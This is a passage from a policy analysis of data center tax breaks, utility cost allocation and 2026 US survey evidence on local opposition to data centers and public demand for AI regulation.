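Georgia's exemption also waives local sales taxes, which could bring the cost per job to around $1 million. If Amazon replaced all the equipment after five years at the same price, the total would double without any new jobs. But the true cost would be far lower if Amazon would otherwise have built in another state, and the table leaves out construction workers.

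Cost per job also depends on which jobs are counted. Virginia's exemption for fiscal 2025 works out at $1.2 million for each new permanent job that year, or $207,000 for each permanent job including existing ones. Including jobs at suppliers and local businesses lowers the figure to about $62,000. JLARC's latest estimate of 29 jobs per $1 million, which Scott reported, implies about $34,000. An opponent and a supporter of the exemption could therefore quote figures that differ by a factor of 35, both based on official sources.

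Texas requires few jobs in exchange for its data center tax break. The owner of a data center larger than 250,000 square feet must invest $500 million and create 40 jobs that pay at least 120% of the area's median salary. A company that spent exactly $500 million on exempt goods would save about $31 million in state tax, or $780,000 per required job. The requirement stays at 40 jobs even if the company spends billions more.

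The industry prefers broader measures. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, commissioned a study by the accounting firm PwC, which found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024. That figure may be a fair measure of the industry's total activity, but it does not show how many of the jobs depended on the tax break.

### Why Loudoun County comes out ahead

Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, is the strongest example of a community that has gained from hosting data centers. It expects $1.3 billion in data center tax revenue this year (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or roughly $3,000 per resident. In 2024, data centers paid $733 million in property taxes, a third of the county's property tax revenue, according to *How do data centers benefit the state’s economy?*, a handout for Minnesota legislators. The Daily Signal's *Data Center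 Tax Break Under Fire* puts their current share of the county's tax revenue at 40%. It quotes the county's economic development director as saying residents understood that data centers were "the reason we were building schools and keeping taxes low."

The county and the state tax data centers differently. Virginia's sales tax applies once, when a company buys a server, but the exemption waives most of it. Loudoun taxes the server as business property every year until the company removes it. When the company replaces an old server, the state forgoes another sales tax payment, while the county gets a newer, more valuable machine to tax. The state collects mainly income and sales taxes from workers, and a data center employs few people.

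The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that two years of investment will bring in $5.35 billion in revenue, with $3.63 billion going to local governments and $1.72 billion to the state. An executive at the data center company Equinix told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption simply moves the revenue from a state sales tax to a local property tax. That is accurate for Loudoun, but a family in a Virginia county without data centers bears part of the state's lost revenue and gets none of Loudoun's property tax.

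Most places are unlikely to match Loudoun's results. JLARC found in 2024 that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets. Some localities had cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract companies. In Georgia, local agencies have given data centers tens of millions of dollars in property tax breaks, and critics have accused Fulton County of undervaluing some of the buildings. Poorer rural counties may also lack the power supply or large, flat sites that companies need, although JLARC thought some could compete for data centers used for AI training.

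If economic dependence makes people resist AI rules, the effect should be easiest to find in Loudoun and harder to find in a county that has waived much of its property tax.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

A new data center can lower or raise other customers' electricity bills, depending on how much new equipment the utility needs to serve it. Utilities have fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, that change little with how much electricity people use, and regulators let them recover those costs from customers. Suppose a small utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so it charges 10 cents per kWh to cover them. A data center then buys another 250 million kWh. The charge falls to 8.8 cents if serving the data center adds $10 million a year in equipment costs, but rises to 12 cents if it adds $50 million.

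The example assumes that everyone pays the same rate. In practice, utilities sort customers into classes, such as households and large industrial users, and state regulators decide how much of each cost every class should pay, a process called cost allocation. The cost of a line that serves only one data center is easy to assign. The decision is harder when a data center uses up the spare capacity on a regional line and the utility has to build another, because the new line serves everyone.

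Data centers can also raise prices through capacity markets. In these markets, the grid operator holds auctions to pay power plant owners for promising to be available when demand is highest. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, pays every accepted plant in an area the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant it needs. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand raises the payment to every plant. Utilities pass the cost on to customers, including those in states with few data centers. PJM buys capacity in advance based on forecast demand, so a data center can affect bills before it opens.

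These wider effects complicate any comparison between people who live near data centers and people who do not. Noise and property taxes are local, but a higher capacity price can raise power bills for people several hundred miles away.

### Whether bills have already risen

The clearest evidence that data centers have raised costs comes from PJM. Its capacity price jumped from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction results without data center demand and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to that demand. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules had also tightened supply, so data center demand raised costs more than it would have if there had been more spare plants.

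National evidence points to causes other than data centers for rising electricity prices. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study from April 2026 found that fuel was the largest reason retail prices rose between 2024 and 2025, according to the National Taxpayers Union. In 30 states, fuel alone raised prices by at least 2%. The laboratory's earlier work, covering 2019 to 2024, found that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew faster, which is consistent with new customers sharing fixed costs.

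The same study found that average wholesale costs for states in the PJM area rose by 0.9 cents per kWh in 2025, and it projected a further rise of 0.6 cents in 2026. If utilities passed these increases on in full, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would see its monthly bill rise by $9 and then by another $6. Data centers probably account for some of this, but the wholesale total combines their effect with those of fuel and other causes.

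Virginia has the most data centers, and JLARC found little sign in 2024 that other customers there were subsidizing their power. An independent study it commissioned concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their service and that existing rates divided costs appropriately. JLARC completed that work before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect, and it expected costs for other customers to rise. It estimated that by 2040, new plants and lines could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill at Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

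Bills also go up for reasons unrelated to data centers. Dominion planned to add about $13 to monthly bills when Virginia rejoined a regional carbon market in July 2026, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. That is close to the bottom of JLARC's range for 2040. A customer who sees only the total can't tell how much came from carbon permits, fuel or demand from data centers.

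Data centers were therefore probably not the main cause of higher bills nationally through 2025. But they already raise capacity costs for other customers in the PJM region, and JLARC's forecast suggests that the effect in Virginia will grow.

### Large-load tariffs and the ratepayer pledge

Utilities also risk building equipment for data centers that never open. At the end of 2025, Dominion had requests from large customers for 70,000 MW, News From The States reported. That is about 14 times the 5,050 MW that Virginia's data centers used in 2024. Developers often request power at several sites and build at only one, so many of these requests will not lead to a data center. If Dominion builds for them, its other customers could have to pay for equipment nobody needs. JLARC warned that a small, customer-owned electric cooperative could go bankrupt if a data center failed to pay a large enough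 bill.

A large-load tariff shifts much of this risk to the data center. Under the AEP Ohio rule, for example, a company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. Such tariffs often also require a long contract, a financial guarantee and a fee for leaving early. These terms also discourage speculative requests by making it expensive to reserve power that a company may not need.

Virginia's regulators approved a similar arrangement for Dominion in November 2025. From 2027, customers with demand of at least 25 MW will form a separate class and sign 14-year contracts. They will pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity. JLARC had suggested a separate class a year earlier to protect other customers.

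Tariffs of this kind work best for equipment that a utility builds and charges for directly. They do much less to limit regional capacity prices, because data centers and households buy from the same limited supply of power plants. A data center can pay its full share and still raise everyone else's costs. To prevent that, companies would have to supply enough new generation or cut their use when the grid is under strain.

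In March 2026, several of the largest companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, volunteered to do some of this by signing a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build or buy the new generation their data centers need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. The pledge does not set electricity rates, and a household cannot use it to challenge a bill. State commissions could make its terms binding by writing them into tariffs, which would also apply to companies that did not sign.

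### The 2026 retreat from tax breaks

Of the 38 states with data center tax incentives, 28 considered reducing or ending them in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax. Most have kept some version. Washington made one of the more targeted changes. Plautz (2026) reported in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* that, from July 1, data center operators there could no longer use the exemption when they replaced or refurbished old servers. The state still gives up tax on new equipment, but no longer on each replacement.

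Virginia had the most public fight. The Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats argued that repeal would break an agreement with the companies. The dispute kept the legislature from passing a budget in its regular session. The final compromise kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kWh on the electricity data centers use, capped at $600 million a year for the whole industry. It left out environmental standards that the House wanted, according to News From The States.

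The new tax recovers less than a third of what the companies reported saving in fiscal 2025. It also gives the state a reason to want data centers. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, pointed out that the revenue was helping about 200,000 Virginians with the cost of health insurance and that the state might gain a stake in further construction. The $600 million cap on the tax limits that incentive. Data centers reach the cap when they use about 6,200 MW around the clock, not far above their 2024 level, and the state refunds anything it collects beyond that. Growth past that point would bring no more money from this tax unless legislators raised the cap.

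Other states have tried smaller changes. Alabama tightened its time limits and Oregon paused its subsidies for further study, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. New York considered capping subsidies for individual projects, and Iowa considered requiring reports on lost revenue. In a presentation for Oregon officials, Harpel (2026) listed Ohio, Arizona and Illinois among the states suspending incentives, and Pennsylvania and Utah among those adding conditions.

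Texas may make the largest change next. Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, voted for the exemption in 2013 and has promised a bill to reform or repeal it in 2027. At the July hearing, the Data Center Coalition warned that full repeal could end Texas's rise as a data center market. In Georgia, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a suspension in 2024. The main exemption there lasts until the end of 2031 unless legislators end it sooner.

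Some companies have also given up tax breaks they could have sought. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would no longer pursue local tax breaks, but this does not affect the state exemption, which is usually worth more.

### What the conditions cover

None of these tax and tariff changes regulates how companies develop or use AI. Their conditions cover investment, jobs, wages, electricity, water, noise and disclosure of the subsidy. JLARC proposed several ways Virginia could use its exemption to influence companies, but these proposals dealt with energy, natural resources, historic sites and nearby homes. Virginia exempts equipment for processing, storing, retrieving or communicating data, so servers that train a powerful AI model qualify on the same terms as servers that hold hospital records.

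Companies accept conditions in exchange for the tax exemption, and a state legislature could in principle require those that train large models to publish safety tests before they receive it. This would be an awkward way to regulate AI, because the company that claims the exemption may be a landlord with no control over its tenant's models, and a developer that disliked the terms could build in another state or pay the tax.

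Taxes and tariffs can still affect AI indirectly by making computing more expensive. Without an exemption, a 6% sales tax makes a company's servers cost 6% more, which could easily change which state it chooses. But the same tax would apply to servers for online shopping, and it wouldn't require the company to test or disclose anything about its AI systems.

Opponents of data centers often complain about secrecy. Minnesota considered a proposal to address this by banning non-disclosure agreements for any project that receives a subsidy. Residents would have learned more about who was building near them and what the state was offering, but the company would not have had to reveal anything about the AI models it planned to run there.

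## National surveys: local opposition and demand for AI regulation

Opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply across the United States in 2026. If that opposition makes people want stricter AI laws, demand for AI regulation should have risen too. In the best pair of surveys, local opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months. Demand for AI regulation rose by about 3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, but the surveys were too small to rule out that local opposition increased demand for regulation.

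### How quickly opposition grew

Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of a trend than comparing different polls. Since January 2026, POLITICO has asked Americans whether they would support or oppose a data center within three miles of their home. At first, 28% opposed one and 37% supported it. By July, 41% opposed it and 24% supported it, according to BTW Media. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported that opposition reached 50% in October.

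In the July results, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes as increasingly polarized. That would fit the cue mechanism, since President Trump promotes data centers and Democrats ran most of the campaign ads attacking them. But opposition rose in both parties between spring and summer, by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, according to two University of Pennsylvania surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

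Pew Research Center asked people how they thought data centers affect the places where they are built. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a January survey of 8,512 adults, and *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a survey of 10,548 in July and August.

| Effect on | Mostly good, January | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, July–August |
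|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 21% |

Views of the quality of life nearby worsened most, by 19 points. In January, a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centers and a quarter had heard a lot. Those who had heard a lot were much more negative. For example, 67% of them thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Hearing about data centers may make people dislike them, in which case opposition would have grown as the news spread, even in places with no project. Or people who already disliked them may pay more attention to the subject.

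### Why polls give such different levels

Two polls of Americans, conducted in the same weeks of March 2026, found very different levels of opposition to a local data center. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported 71% opposed and 27% in favor, while Annenberg found 49% opposed and 21% in favor.

Most of that gap probably comes from the surveys' different answer choices. Gallup let people choose only between favoring and opposing construction, strongly or somewhat. Annenberg also let them choose neither, and 30% did. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

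A middle option can't explain the difference between two other polls. Volcovici and Lange reported a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% opposed a data center in their community and 14% accepted one. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported an August poll by Public First in which 46% were opposed and 26% were in favor.

| Survey | When in 2026 | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
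|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | January | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Volcovici and Lange | June | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| BTW Media | July | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Route Fifty | August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

Public First conducted both the July poll for POLITICO and the August poll, and their results in the last column are nearly identical and well below the summer figures from Annenberg and Reuters. The firm's way of finding respondents or ordering its questions may produce lower opposition, although the table does not show which. POLITICO's three-mile wording probably isn't the cause, because mentioning a short distance should increase opposition. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) surveyed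 2,702 voters in April and found that support for construction nationally was below 40%, and support for construction in voters' own communities or near their homes was lower still.

Calling the building an "AI data center" seems to matter less. When Change Research tested both versions, 55% were opposed if the question mentioned AI and 51% if it did not. If each version went to half the sample, that gap is about as large as the margin of error. The label may matter more to some groups. In the August survey, which Public First ran with a technology think tank, support among the youngest adults varied depending on whether the data center was for online banking or AI, according to ITIF's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development* (2026).

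Most later polls found between 57% and 75% opposed. University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* used wording close to Gallup's, added a "no opinion" option and found 65% opposed. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports a similar result. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57% of voters opposed. Comparing only this figure with Gallup's from March would suggest that opposition had fallen by 14 points, but it rose in every poll that repeated a question.

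### What changed between spring and summer

The Annenberg surveys are the most useful for studying spillover because they measured opinions on both local data centers and AI regulation twice. The research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Each time, it asked whether they would support or oppose new data centers in their area, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

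| Answer | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Strongly oppose them | 31% | 44% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 42% | 39% |

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes demand for regulation as unchanged. The rise from 65% to 68% was not statistically significant.

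Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which makes the results stronger evidence than two polls of different people would be. When the respondents differ, an apparent change in opinion may only reflect who answered. Among the 1,241, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data) of 9.0 to 16.1. Demand for AI regulation rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1). Local opposition therefore clearly grew faster than demand for AI regulation.

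The results also make it unlikely that growing pessimism about AI caused the rise in local opposition, because expectations of AI's effect on the country did not worsen during those months. Existing dislike of AI could still explain why some people opposed data centers to begin with, or why others turned against them after hearing about them.

Opposition to a local data center also differed little between people who use AI and people who don't. Of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it. But 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of non-users. AI use in the spring did not predict opposition in the summer either.

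Heavy users were somewhat less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little about AI (63% versus 71%). People can therefore agree about a local data center while disagreeing about AI and, to a lesser extent, about how much to regulate it.

### How much spillover the surveys could have missed

A survey can miss a real change if its sample is too small. For two separate samples, the standard error of a change, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

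√{*D* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]}

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who said "too little" in spring and summer, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. *D* is the design effect, which accounts for the precision lost when a pollster weights the sample to resemble the population. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for the summer survey, so its 1,320 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790 people.

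If the spring survey had the same design effect, the standard error is 2.4 points. A change has to be about twice that, or 4.6 points, to be statistically significant. Annenberg's published interval for the full samples, −2.1 to 7.2, implies nearly the same threshold. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which here would require a rise of 6.6 points.

| | Full samples | People interviewed twice |
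|---|---|---|
| Estimated rise in "too little" | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smallest significant rise | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Rise with an 80% chance of detection | 6.6 points | 5.3 points |

The surveys could easily have missed a real increase of 4 or 5 points in demand for AI regulation. But they rule out a rise as large as the rise in local opposition, and they make a fall unlikely. If hosting data centers made some people defend AI companies against regulation, the effect was too small or too local to lower the national figure much.

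An undetected rise of 4 points might sound minor, but it could represent almost complete spillover among new opponents. Suppose the 12.5% of people who became opponents, on balance, had the same views of AI regulation as everyone else in the spring. About 65% of them would already have said "too little," leaving only 35% who could switch to that answer. If every one of those people had switched, national demand would have risen by:

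12.5 × 0.35 ≈ 4.4 points

Even that would not quite have been statistically significant in the full samples. An analysis of the people interviewed twice would have detected it only about 60% of the time. The estimated rise of 3.4 points is consistent both with no spillover and with most of the new opponents who could switch having done so.

The effect of local disputes is even harder to detect in a national sample. Annenberg did not report whether respondents lived near a proposed data center, and many people who turned against data centers probably had no project nearby. If 10% of respondents had lived through a local dispute and it raised their demand for AI regulation by 20 points, the national figure would rise by 2 points. A 20-point increase would matter a great deal to a county's politics, but Annenberg's surveys would almost certainly not detect the 2-point national change.

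A significant rise would not have proved spillover either, because AI was in the news for many other reasons that could have changed opinions. Researchers could use Annenberg's data for a better test by checking whether people who turned against local data centers were more likely to start wanting more AI regulation than people whose views of data centers stayed the same. The published results give only the overall changes.

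### Whether the same answer hides stronger feelings

Annenberg's question about data centers could detect changes in intensity because it separated strong from moderate opposition. The entire increase was in strong opposition, which rose by 13 points while moderate opposition fell by 2. The AI regulation question did not measure intensity, so a person who mildly favored AI rules in the spring and felt strongly about them by summer would have answered "too little" both times.

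Some evidence suggests that people came to care more about AI. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reported that the share of Americans naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December 2025, to 16%, though AI remained far behind the cost of living and jobs. Opinions of AI also fell over the same period, whereas Annenberg found that expectations of AI's effect on the country were stable between spring and summer. The two surveys covered different months, and people can come to like AI less without changing those expectations.

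An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These results show that AI matters to more people as a political issue, but none links the increase to data centers.

Among Democrats, 80% said the government had done too little, so the national figure of 68% could still rise. Most of the other respondents thought the current amount of regulation was about right, and some may be hard to persuade.

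Much of the demand for AI regulation came before the 2026 surge in local opposition. In December 2025, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 60% of Americans wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society. Most had heard little or nothing about new data center construction, and they were even less likely to have heard of a data center planned near them. Local disputes can't have created most of that demand, although they could have added to it or made people more willing to act on it.

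General views of AI are a more obvious source of demand for regulation. In the spring, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

### Asking about both kinds of rule

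*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans. In the survey, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% said it was doing too little to regulate data centers. At least 54% must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 154%.

The figures were almost the same within each party.

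| Group | Too little regulation of AI | Too little regulation of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86% | 88% |
| Independents and others | 72% | 73% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% |

Many people may see data centers and AI as one subject, or they may want tighter rules on large technology companies whatever the companies are doing. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, who conducted a survey for a University of Southern California podcast, call distrust of those companies a key predictor of wanting regulation. In their survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers, while 59% distrusted the national government.

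The similarity could also come from the questionnaire. People tend to give the same answer to two questions that share the same wording and choices, particularly if they have no settled opinion. Some respondents may also have taken "regulate AI" to include rules on data centers' power and water use. The survey does not measure local opposition, because someone who wants data centers regulated may be happy to live near one that follows the rules.

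Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in July that a majority of voters did not want a data center nearby, but that voters did not want Congress to get involved. Someone might hold both views because they think the county should decide, and they could still either support or oppose having Congress regulate AI models.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, combined the two subjects in a single question in its June poll of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 57% would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, while 38% would keep out one with safety guardrails (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The result suggests that AI rules could make some data centers more acceptable. But almost any proposal sounds better with "safety guardrails" attached, and voters in a real zoning dispute can't make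 their approval conditional on an AI law.

### Why opponents say they are opposed

Few opponents give AI as their reason. After its March survey, Gallup ran a web survey in April that asked people to explain their position in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) reports the main results for opponents, who could mention more than one reason.

| Reason for opposing a local AI data center | Share of opponents |
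|---|---|
| Use of local resources, such as water and energy | 50% |
| Quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Economic effects | 14% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |

Of the 71% of Americans who were opposed, 14% mentioned AI, or roughly one in ten of all adults. That is low given that Gallup had described the data center as supporting AI in its original question. Supporters also gave mostly local reasons, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% tax revenue.

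Opposition was also more strongly associated with concern about the environment than with concern about energy. Among people worried about the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who were not worried, a gap of 26 points. For worry about energy supply and prices, the gap was only 8 points.

Public First's head of research, Seb Wride, interprets the opposition differently. In ITIF's announcement of the August survey, he argued that it reflected "growing concern about AI in general" as well as about water and energy. The survey asked about ten kinds of local development, and data centers were the least popular. Even a new power plant had 35% support, compared with 26% for a data center. Fear of resource use alone might not produce that result, since a power plant also has drawbacks for people nearby. But a power plant supplies local people with electricity, and many residents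 may not see what they would get from a data center.

Both accounts could be partly right. People answer open-ended questions with the reasons that come to mind first, and someone who dislikes AI may mention water because it seems a more acceptable objection at a county hearing. The two surveys were also four months apart. Still, Annenberg's finding that heavy AI users were about as opposed as non-users fits the reasons people gave Gallup better than it fits Wride's account.

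Local objections may also be changing what people dislike about AI. Americans grew more concerned about AI's environmental impact in the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In Annenberg's summer survey, 48% expected AI to harm environmental protection and sustainability over the next decade. Someone who extends a worry about one data center's water supply to AI as a whole may want limits on water use without having any opinion about how companies test their models.

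### Americans compared with people elsewhere

Americans were the least supportive of building more data centers in a Public First poll of 15 large countries, with only 26% in favor, according to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*. About a third of people in the United Kingdom, Germany and France were in favor, as were 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria.

Local disputes may help explain the American result, since residents have fought data centers in nearly every state. Campaign messages, distrust of technology companies and different expectations about jobs could also explain it. The gap between the United States and Western Europe is small enough that the American result may not need a special explanation. Public First may have surveyed people online, as it did in its August poll of Americans. If so, its samples in India and Nigeria would have missed many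 people without internet access, who may be less enthusiastic about data centers.

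## People who live near data centers compared with people who do not

National surveys combine residents who have lived through a data center dispute with people who have only read about one. Comparing people who live near data centers with people who do not comes closer to showing how hosting a data center affects attitudes. So far, both groups seem to view data centers similarly. None of the surveys that looked at distance reported views on AI regulation by distance, so they do not directly test whether local data center politics affects those views.

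### Pew's five-mile comparison

The largest comparison, by Seets and Radde (2026) in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, uses Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults and Data Center Map, an industry database of operating and planned data centers. They estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center and another 4% live within five miles of only a planned one. "Planned" includes buildings under construction and land a company is holding for later.

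People who lived near an existing or planned data center were about as likely as everyone else to have heard of data centers. They also gave similar answers about how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Answers differed far more by how much people had heard about data centers. The article gives no percentages for people who lived near one or for those who did not, but a sample of this size can detect a gap of about 3 points, so a large average difference between the two groups is unlikely.

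However, people five miles from a data center are unlikely to hear its cooling fans. In Ontario, Stokes found that the effect of wind turbines on votes faded out beyond about 3 km. A circle of that radius has only 14% of the area of a five-mile circle. Suppose residents were spread evenly, and a data center raised opposition by 10 points within 3 km and had no effect farther out. Average opposition within five miles would then rise by only 1.4 points, which Pew would have missed. The actual increase would probably be somewhat larger, because nine in ten data centers have another one within five miles, but it could still be too small to detect.

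Most of the people Pew counted as neighbors probably live in cities, where 87% of operating data centers are. Someone in a city may pass a data center every day without noticing it. By contrast, 67% of planned data centers are in rural areas, and many current disputes are about planned centers. People who live near only a planned data center make up less than a tenth of Pew's neighbors, so their views could differ sharply from other people's without changing the overall result.

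### What predicts opposition better than distance

Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises AI labs and technology startups, surveyed registered voters nationwide for *Behind the Backlash* (2026), with extra respondents in five states where companies are building data centers. The firm polled 6,872 people through online panels in May, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, and found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one.

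Attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*. This is some of the better evidence that attitudes to AI shape opposition to data centers, rather than the reverse. The result fits less well with Annenberg's finding that heavy AI users were nearly as opposed as people who never used AI, although people can use AI often and still distrust the companies that make it.

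Milltown's result doesn't show that living near a data center has little effect on the people who do. A national survey can make a strong local influence look weak because few people experience it. Let *q* be the share of people exposed to an influence, *d* the amount by which it raises their opposition and *p* the overall share who are opposed. The influence then accounts for this much of the variation in opposition:

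*d*² × *q*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose 34% of all voters are opposed, and 8% of voters know of a data center nearby, which raises their opposition by 20 points. Knowing of one would account for only about 1% of the variation in opposition among voters. If half of voters distrusted AI companies, and this also raised their opposition by 20 points, distrust would account for more than 4%. Distrust would then be the better predictor nationally, even though the effect on each group was the same size.

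A local dispute over a data center may also cause someone to distrust AI companies. In an analysis like Milltown's, that person would add to the evidence that attitudes matter, even though the distrust came from the dispute.

### What the 8% figure means

Milltown's most quoted result is that 8% of opponents said they knew of at least one data center near their home. Axios gave this wording but opened its story by saying that only a small fraction of opponents live near one, which the result doesn't show. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) makes the same mistake. Many people evidently live near a data center without knowing it, since Pew's maps show that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one.

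The 8% suggests that most opponents are not reacting to a nearby data center they know about. But residents fighting a proposed data center could truthfully answer that they know of none near home, because it is not yet built.

The figure also can't show whether proximity makes people more or less opposed, because that depends on how many of the people who aren't opposed know of a data center nearby. In a survey of 1,000 people, for example, 350 might be opposed, which is close to Milltown's share. If 8% of those 350 know of a data center near home, that is 28 people. The table gives two possibilities for the other 650.

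| | Know of one nearby | Do not know of one |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 28 | 322 |
| Not opposed, if 2% know of one | 13 | 637 |
| Not opposed, if 20% know of one | 130 | 520 |

The headline is consistent with higher, lower or equal opposition among people who know of a data center nearby, depending on how many people who are not opposed also know of one. If 2% of the people who are not opposed know of one, 41 people in the survey do and 28 of them are opposed, or 68%, compared with 34% of everyone else. If the share is 20%, opposition is 18% among people who know of one and 38% among everyone else. If it is 8%, opposition is 35% in both groups.

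Bove's article reports that 23% of all respondents thought a data center might be near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. The figure for opponents is also 8%, so if both figures are correct, opponents were no more likely than average to know of a data center near their home. But the article may have mistakenly applied the figure for opponents to the whole sample.

### Virginia since 2023

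Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and voters there have become much less comfortable with new ones. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports a March 2026 poll of 1,101 registered voters by The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School. In the poll, 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023. Among Democrats, the share fell by 44 points to 28%. In a separate question, 59% of voters said data centers were harming the local environment. Someone can see harm and still accept a data center for the revenue, so that figure does not measure opposition.

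To attribute the decline to hosting, researchers would need to know how opinion changed elsewhere:

Effect of hosting = change in Virginia − change in similar states with few data centers

Support for a nearby data center fell 34 points in Virginia. The Post and the Schar School polled only Virginians, so the change in other states is unknown, but it was probably large, since national opposition to a nearby data center nearly doubled during 2026, according to POLITICO. Support also fell in parts of Virginia far from the main data center cluster near Washington. Living close to a data center therefore can't explain the whole change, although Virginians who live far from the cluster still share the state's budget and much of its political news.

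The poll included 160 interviews in Loudoun County, where data centers supply a large share of local tax revenue. Of the voters interviewed there, 51% said data centers helped fund local government. But only 25% said data centers had a good effect on property tax rates, and 51% thought they were making their tax bills worse, although the county had cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade. People who don't notice a financial benefit have little reason to defend the industry that provides it, so economic dependence may have only a weak effect on attitudes, even where the money is greatest.

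The poll included only 160 interviews in Loudoun, so each Loudoun figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, if weighting reduces precision there as much as it does statewide. A difference between Loudoun and the rest of Virginia would have to be nearly 14 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Comparing states

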